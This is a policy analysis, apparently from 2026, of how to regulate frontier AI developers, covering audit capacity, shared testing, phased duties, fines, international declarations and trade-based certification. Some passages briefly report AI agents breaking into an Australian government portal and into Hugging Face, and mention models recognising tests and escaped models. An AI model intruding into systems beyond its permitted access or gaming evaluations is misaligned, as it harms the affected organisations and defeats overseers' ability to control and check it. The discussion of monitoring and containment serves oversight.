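Another possibility is to extend audits to more developers as qualified auditors become available. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If 100 of these people could do audits, working in teams of ten and taking six months per audit, they could complete 20 a year. That would be enough for the largest American developers but not for everyone who builds on their work.

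*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) describes the same shortage. Accounting firms know how to check a company against its stated controls but lack experience with frontier models. Evaluation laboratories have that experience, but many have research relationships with the developers they would audit. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company and would benefit from more demand, but their description seems fair.

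Making the audits wait until there are enough auditors would be risky. Few people will train for a job that no law yet requires, and developers would have a reason to say the supply was still too small. Delays in the European standards gave companies a similar argument for postponing the AI Act's duties. A fixed start date avoids these problems, and officials can then decide the order of audits based on how many auditors are available, beginning with the models that look most dangerous.

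Shared testing would help small developers more directly. Judging by UK AISI's figures, running a test can be cheap. At list prices, one attempt by GLM-5.2 at a long simulated attack cost an estimated $46, and one by DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19. The expensive part is building the simulated networks and employing people who understand the results. A public laboratory could do that once, test every developer's models, and keep the secret parts of M in one place. Biological tests that involve human volunteers would cost more per model, but the argument for sharing them is the same.

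Public laboratories can also work quickly. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI had preliminary results before then. If public funding were unavailable, an industry body could pay for the testing. Lawfare published a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Such a body could base its fees on revenue, as FINRA partly does, and test small members' models for little or nothing.

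### Whether lighter rules for small firms protect competition

The best evidence that uniform rules favour large firms comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the research. Frey and Presidente found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Demirer and colleagues found that firms stored 26% less data, but this raised their production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6%. The overall costs were modest, but they fell on small firms, while large firms benefited as markets became more concentrated. The review concludes that the largest companies should have the heaviest duties.

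This is a good reason not to give every developer the same paperwork, but rules that apply only to large firms may not burden them much. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's study of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that only the modest proposals became law, and that these mirror what the industry already does. A developer that has published a framework for years pays little extra when a law requires one. Few firms would hold their revenue below $500 million to avoid first-year costs of $562,000.

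Large developers could still gain an advantage from being the only ones with audits. One hope in *Frontier AI Auditing* is that insurers and business customers will come to prefer audited models. If they do, an exempt start-up might lose customers, or have to buy an audit that the law doesn't require. Access to shared tests would reduce this problem, because a small developer could show customers an official result.

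Some of the concern for small firms seems exaggerated. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark thought the early New York bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies". But the version that passed the legislature in 2025 applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power.

### The form of phasing that survives

Deferring every duty for small developers does not work, because they trail large developers by less time than government deferrals usually last. Regulators could instead phase in each duty separately, giving small developers more time only for duties that are expensive and can safely wait.

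| Duty | Who has it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Every developer above a low threshold for compute, spending or benchmark scores | At once |
| Submit new models for M, with free testing for small firms | The same developers | At once, before release or substantial internal use |
| Protect the weights and limit access | Any developer whose model fails M | As soon as it fails |
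| Publish a full safety framework | Large spenders, and any developer whose model fails M | Within a few months of qualifying |
| Pay for an annual audit | The same developers, with the most dangerous models first | From a fixed date, or a few months after qualifying if that is later |

Under these rules, the mid-sized firm would report incidents and take a free test, and would have no other duties unless its spending grew. The private laboratory would have the same main duties as the giant, even though it has no customers. The distiller would learn before publishing its model's weights that the model fails M, and publishing them would then be illegal.

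The distiller remains the hardest case, because the threshold has to be low enough to include it. A threshold of 10^24 operations would do so, but it would also include many harmless models, and the public laboratory would have to test them all or screen them with a quicker method. A later distiller might need only 10^23 operations. Officials would therefore have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow them to do.

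## Conditions for success: shared objectives, enforcement and settled knowledge

A timetable for small developers helps little if governments disagree about what a standard is for or cannot tell who is following it. The table compares the seven cases on these points. FINRA and NERC belong to one case but have separate rows because their supervisors and penalties differ.

| Case | Objective | Author | Endorser | Checker | Penalty | Result so far |
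|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU accounting standards | Useful, comparable accounts | IASB | European Commission | National authorities | Varies by member state | Law across the EU, with one carve-out in force for two decades |
| Climate disclosure standards | Informing investors | ISSB | Each jurisdiction | National regulators | Varies by jurisdiction | 35 adopters by July 2026, but several delays for smaller firms |
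| FINRA | Honest dealing by brokers | FINRA | SEC | FINRA and the SEC | Fines, expulsion | Regular discipline, but many offenders stay in the industry |
| NERC | Preventing large blackouts | Industry drafting teams | FERC | Regional bodies, NERC and FERC | About $1.58 million per violation per day | No blackout on the scale of 2003 |
| EU harmonised AI standards | Protecting health, safety and rights | CEN and CENELEC | European Commission | National authorities, assessors | Fines under the AI Act | One standard approved, duties postponed |
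| EU code of practice | Limiting systemic risk | Independent experts | European Commission, without making it binding | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaching the Act | Most leading Western developers signed; no fines yet |
| US state laws | Limiting catastrophic risk | Each developer | None | State officials; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Public frameworks, no common test |
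| Planned standards authority | Safer frontier models | The authority | None | Auditors it approves | Undecided | No launch yet |

The older bodies had several advantages at once. When NERC's standards became mandatory, for example, the industry agreed on their purpose, had used them for decades and faced a regulator that could fine it. Seven cases cannot show how much each advantage contributed, but they do allow comparisons between a case that had a particular advantage and one that lacked it.

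### Goal, acceptable risk and method

Two governments may share the goal of stopping AI from helping terrorists build biological weapons but still disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful model, or about how to measure that risk.

Dozens of jurisdictions could adopt the ISSB's standards because their securities regulators already shared its goal of having companies inform investors, although this narrow goal left out harm to everyone else. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act lacked a common goal because "risk" meant something different in each, so the EU needed a standard of its own.

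Disagreement about acceptable risk does less damage if one authority can settle it, as FERC did when it ordered NERC to remove the word "widespread" from the substation standard. Nobody has that authority over the United States, China and the EU together.

Countries could still share a method while accepting different levels of risk. Suppose the biological-weapons test M measures the share of volunteers who complete a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, and 20% succeed. Country A blocks models that score above 10%, and country B blocks those above 30%. One laboratory could run M once, and each country could apply its own limit to the result.

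This works for a model that people can use only through its developer, because the developer can withhold it from customers in country A. It fails if a developer in country B publishes the model's weights, since anyone in country A can then download them. For open-weight models, the most permissive country would effectively set the limit for all the others.

### Who gains when private experts write the rules

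Agreement on a goal also does not settle whose method prevails. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that money and technical skill do not guarantee firms influence in private bodies that write global rules. Firms also need early information about a proposal and a way to present a common position, and their home country's institutions largely determine whether they have these.

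European countries had well-coordinated national bodies that fed into ISO and IEC, so European firms tended to do better in product standards than American firms, whose domestic system was fragmented. In accounting, however, American interests had an advantage because the United States had a single national board, the FASB, while the Europeans were divided. The losing side learned about a draft too late to change it and then had to pay to adapt.

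Evidence from AI partly fits this account. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi report on interviews with 50 experts who write AI standards, use them or work for competing institutions. Some interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several countries' committees, which matters because each country has one vote in ISO and IEC. Members from poorer countries often abstain. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

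But several of the most advanced developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that such companies have little tradition of working in these bodies and little reason to learn how. Under the planned standards authority, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would instead know about each proposal first, while open-source developers, Chinese companies and foreign governments might see it only when it was nearly finished. A government that later endorsed the text would be adopting choices that its own companies and citizens had little chance to influence.

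### What governments have agreed on

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on controlling frontier AI. The version in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

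The signatories want AI to remain under human control. They call on companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate common standards, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models reach certain capabilities. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not specify those capabilities. The statement therefore sets a goal and names some kinds of safeguard, but leaves the acceptable level of risk and the choice of tests to be decided later.

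The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at first. In November, Britain, France and Japan signed a second text, the declaration that Cohere also signed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. At least 24 countries have now signed one or both texts.

The Paris Declaration is more specific about the dangers, which include cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Its signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" allows for endorsement, since an authority could recognise a standard that a private body wrote. But the declaration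 sets no deadlines and doesn't define an unacceptable level of risk.

The American government has a different view of who should control the risk. Two days before the September statement, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Ten days after the vow, he signed the accord under which each company hires its own auditor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Hugging Face break-in on the company's management rather than on its AI agents, as Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports. The administration seems to accept that frontier models need controls, but it prefers to make companies responsible for choosing them.

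China signed neither declaration, but Chinese and American officials pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Jakarta Post reports that they discussed a channel for communicating concerns. Such a channel requires much less agreement than a standard, because each government could warn the other about an escaped model without accepting the other's tests or opening its own laboratories to inspection.

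Disagreement about method is also common among people who work at the same companies, so a long list of signatures can hide disputes that a drafting committee would have to resolve. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory from OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and one from Google thought deliberately controlling the pace might do more harm than good. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

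### Authorities with powers and authorities with testers

The American grid had much the same standards body before and after its standards became enforceable. The lack of another blackout like that of 2003 is only weak evidence that fines helped, but the voluntary rules clearly failed to make FirstEnergy trim its trees. Research on accounting standards also suggests that enforcement matters, since liquidity improved mainly in countries that had changed their enforcement as well as their standards.

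The EU's AI Office, backed by the Commission's power to impose fines, comes closest to having the powers needed to regulate frontier AI, but it may have too few staff.

The UK AI Security Institute has the opposite problem. It can test models, but as a research body it cannot fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a release by Australian campaigners, puts the UK institute's budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at over 100. The ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light* gives OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 as $19 billion, so OpenAI spent the equivalent of the institute's annual budget in less than two days.

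That comparison makes the institute look weaker than it is. An examiner does not need to spend as much as the company that builds the product, and there are few frontier developers to examine. If the institute concentrated on ten developers, it would have £6.6 million for each, whereas FINRA has about $510,000 per member firm. Access is a bigger problem than funding. Even in the Paris Declaration, developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them room to refuse.

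The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models without being a regulator. More staff would help it keep up with new releases, but it still could not punish a developer that ignored its findings.

Australia plans to combine the two functions. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI and propose a new regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers operating in Australia would have six duties:

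- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes

The regulator would impose penalties and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The Attorney-General's Department says the institute had begun testing frontier systems before the government announced the new duties. But Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reports that the government pledged A$29.9 million to set up the institute, while the ADM+S Centre says Britain allocated about A$460 million to its own institute in 2025. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the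 Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people were in the plan.

The plan does not yet specify which developers it covers, when the duties start or how large the penalties are. According to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, the bill is expected to reach parliament in early 2027. If the final text lets the regulator recognise outside standards, the sixth duty could be used to give M legal force in Australia. It could equally remain a duty to follow requirements written by the government.

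### When a fine is large enough

A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if complying costs less than the expected fine, which is the chance of being fined multiplied by the amount. For example, a 25% chance of a $4 million fine is worth $1 million to avoid.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. The same share of a $50,000 income would be $100.

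The table shows how likely a fine has to be before complying is cheaper than risking the fine. The two compliance costs are $562,000, the highest first-year estimate for New York's early bill at $200 an hour, and an assumed $10 million for a test that delays a release. For simplicity, the table treats a euro as a dollar.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance needed if compliance costs $562,000 | Chance needed if it costs $10 million |
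|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 56% | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU, developer with turnover of €500 million | €15 million | 4% | 67% |
| NERC's daily maximum, for 30 days | $47 million | 1.2% | 21% |
| EU, developer with turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 0.1% | 1.7% |

California's fine could make a developer complete its paperwork, but it would not persuade a purely self-interested company to accept a costly delay. A daily fine works better because it grows until the violation ends. The EU's percentage-based maximum works better for large companies because it rises with their turnover.

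These figures assume that officials impose the maximum fine, which they seldom do. If they impose a tenth of it, the chance of a fine has to be ten times as high. On the other hand, a developer may commit several violations at once, and also risks lawsuits and the loss of customers. Some companies would follow the law even without the threat of a fine, so the calculation is most useful for those that would not.

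Detection is the weaker part of the formula for AI. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics. Australian authorities learned of it only in September, when OpenAI emailed a public mailbox, according to cash.ch. The government could not have punished the break-in during those three months because it did not know about it.

Fines can discourage reporting. Suppose a developer would be fined $1 million for an incident it reported, and officials have a 20% chance of discovering an incident it hid. Without an extra penalty for concealment, hiding the incident costs $200,000 on average. That penalty, added to the original fine, would have to exceed $4 million for reporting to cost less than hiding. NERC's regional bodies deal with this partly by closing minor cases without a fine, and the Australian government's review of the OpenAI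 incident recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses.

Penalties other than fines may matter more to a very rich company. FINRA can expel a broker from the business, which costs the firm far more than any normal fine. The Australian review suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). A recognised standard could help a court decide which steps are reasonable.

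### What experts know well enough to standardise

NERC's rule on trees became enforceable less than four years after the 2003 blackout, because engineers had long known how far branches should be from a power line. Wind and solar plants were newer and harder to understand, and their standard took more than twice as long, although companies' reluctance to pay caused part of that delay. The EU's AI standards have missed their deadlines for a similar mix of reasons.

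Roberts and Ziosi recommend that traditional bodies such as ISO write general rules on well-established, or "trailing-edge", problems rather than try to "standardise the frontier". They would leave the newest technical questions to AI safety institutes and industry groups that can move faster than ISO, whose standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop.

The recommendation depends on a distinction between a standard, which governs procedure, and a specification, which gives exact technical requirements. A standard might require developers to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons, have another laboratory repeat the test, and name the person who decides on release. The test itself would be a specification, with particular tasks, a scoring method and perhaps a pass mark. ISO could take two years to develop the standard, while a safety institute could replace the test as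 soon as models learned to recognise it.

The evidence for this advice comes from Roberts and Ziosi's study of fairness and bias in language models, where countries disagree about the goal itself. A test common in the United States treats a group's selection rate as potentially discriminatory if it is less than 80% of the most favoured group's rate. An interviewee pointed out that using this test would be illegal in Britain. The goal should be easier to agree on for biological weapons, because hardly any government wants models to help with them. The argument about speed still applies, perhaps more strongly, because dangerous capabilities can appear with each new model.

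One reply is that a standards body can publish an interim text and revise it quickly. The EU's code of practice took just over nine months, and Hassabis suggested updating tests every quarter. ISO and IEC also have faster procedures, including one that lets outside organisations submit their own specifications for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think these procedures are still slow compared with AI development and that their lighter scrutiny makes capture by companies easier.

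The reply seems right about specifications but wrong about who should issue them. The code was finished quickly partly because it did not choose a test or a pass mark, which M would have to supply. A safety institute could publish an interim M without waiting for 45 national members to agree. To limit capture, the law could refer to the latest version of M approved by a public authority. A developer could then help draft M2 but could not by itself weaken the binding test.

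Some frontier safety problems are less new than others. According to Lianhe Zaobao, a UN scientific panel reported in September 2026 that the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face reflected neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel recommended layered protections like those used in aviation and nuclear power. For AI agents, these would include restricting their tools, recording their activity, monitoring their behaviour and being able to shut them down.

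A committee could start with these controls. An auditor doesn't need to know how to measure a model's intentions to check whether a test environment has internet access or complete logs. Better containment would address a kind of accident that has already happened at several companies. M would still be necessary, because a model can give dangerous advice without escaping.

Even a good standard may have few users unless a law backs it. Roberts and Ziosi note that technology companies readily adopt standards that let their products work together, which is why newer organisations were able to displace ISO in internet standards. But an AI model works without a safety standard, and much of the standard's benefit goes to people outside the company. Roberts and Ziosi therefore think governments or customers usually have to provide the incentive to adopt one.

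### Certifying countries instead of companies

A government can require companies in its market to follow a standard, but it has little control over a developer that operates entirely elsewhere. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes using trade to close this gap. States would create an International AI Organization to check whether each jurisdiction regulated its own developers properly. Participating states would refuse imports from jurisdictions that failed.

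The process would work in four steps:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state writes them into its law and supervises its own companies.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and supervision, and certifies the state if they are good enough.
4. Certified states ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and may stop exporting specialised chips to them.

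Suppose country C lets developers ignore M and loses its certificate. Its AI companies could no longer sell to certified countries, and neither could its car makers if they used a model from C to design their cars. The car makers would therefore have a reason to press the government for better supervision. A developer in C could not solve the problem by hiring a good auditor, because the certificate belongs to the country.

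Trager and colleagues also want a state's certificate to be revocable if it keeps trading with uncertified states. Normally each country is tempted to leave the enforcement of an agreement to others. Under this rule, a country that stopped enforcing the trade ban would risk losing its own access to the market.

International aviation has worked on a similar principle for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well states supervise their airlines. The United States also assesses foreign aviation authorities itself, and if a country's authority fails, its airlines cannot start new services to American airports. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks elsewhere then examine transactions with those countries more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive.

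AI is much harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. An official can see which country registered a plane, but cannot tell by looking at a car which AI model helped design it. Open weights are even harder to stop, because a person can download them without buying anything from C. The chip controls would be easier to enforce, but they would not affect models that developers had already trained.

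The largest obstacle is that the system needs the main AI powers to take part. If Britain, France, Japan and Canada certified one another and the United States stayed out, the four countries would have to ban American models or exempt them, which would defeat the purpose. Their companies depend on those models, so a ban would hurt them at least as much as the developers. The aviation and anti-money-laundering systems are poor precedents in this respect, because the United States helped build both and offered a market that other countries could not do without.

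Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of states could start and admit others later. That could work for an agreement on how to run and share tests, which benefits even a small group. Trade restrictions need both a group whose market is large enough to matter and agreement on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues propose the system only for subjects where such agreement exists.

Trade law raises another difficulty, because an import ban can be a disguised way to protect domestic companies. Roberts and Ziosi explain that World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with exceptions if a standard would not achieve a legitimate aim. A ban based on a widely accepted M would therefore probably be easier to defend than one based on a test by three American developers.

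Developing countries might reasonably fear losing access to trade because they lack inspectors. Trager and colleagues propose that the international organisation monitor firms on behalf of countries that ask for help, and that countries without frontier developers have seats on its board. Leading AI states fear that foreign inspectors would steal their developers' secrets. Leaving inspections to each country's own regulator reduces that risk, but the organisation then has to trust regulators who may want to protect a national champion.

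In 2023, Trager and colleagues thought states could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Three years later, the signatories of the September statement were still asking UN members to explore creating an institution.
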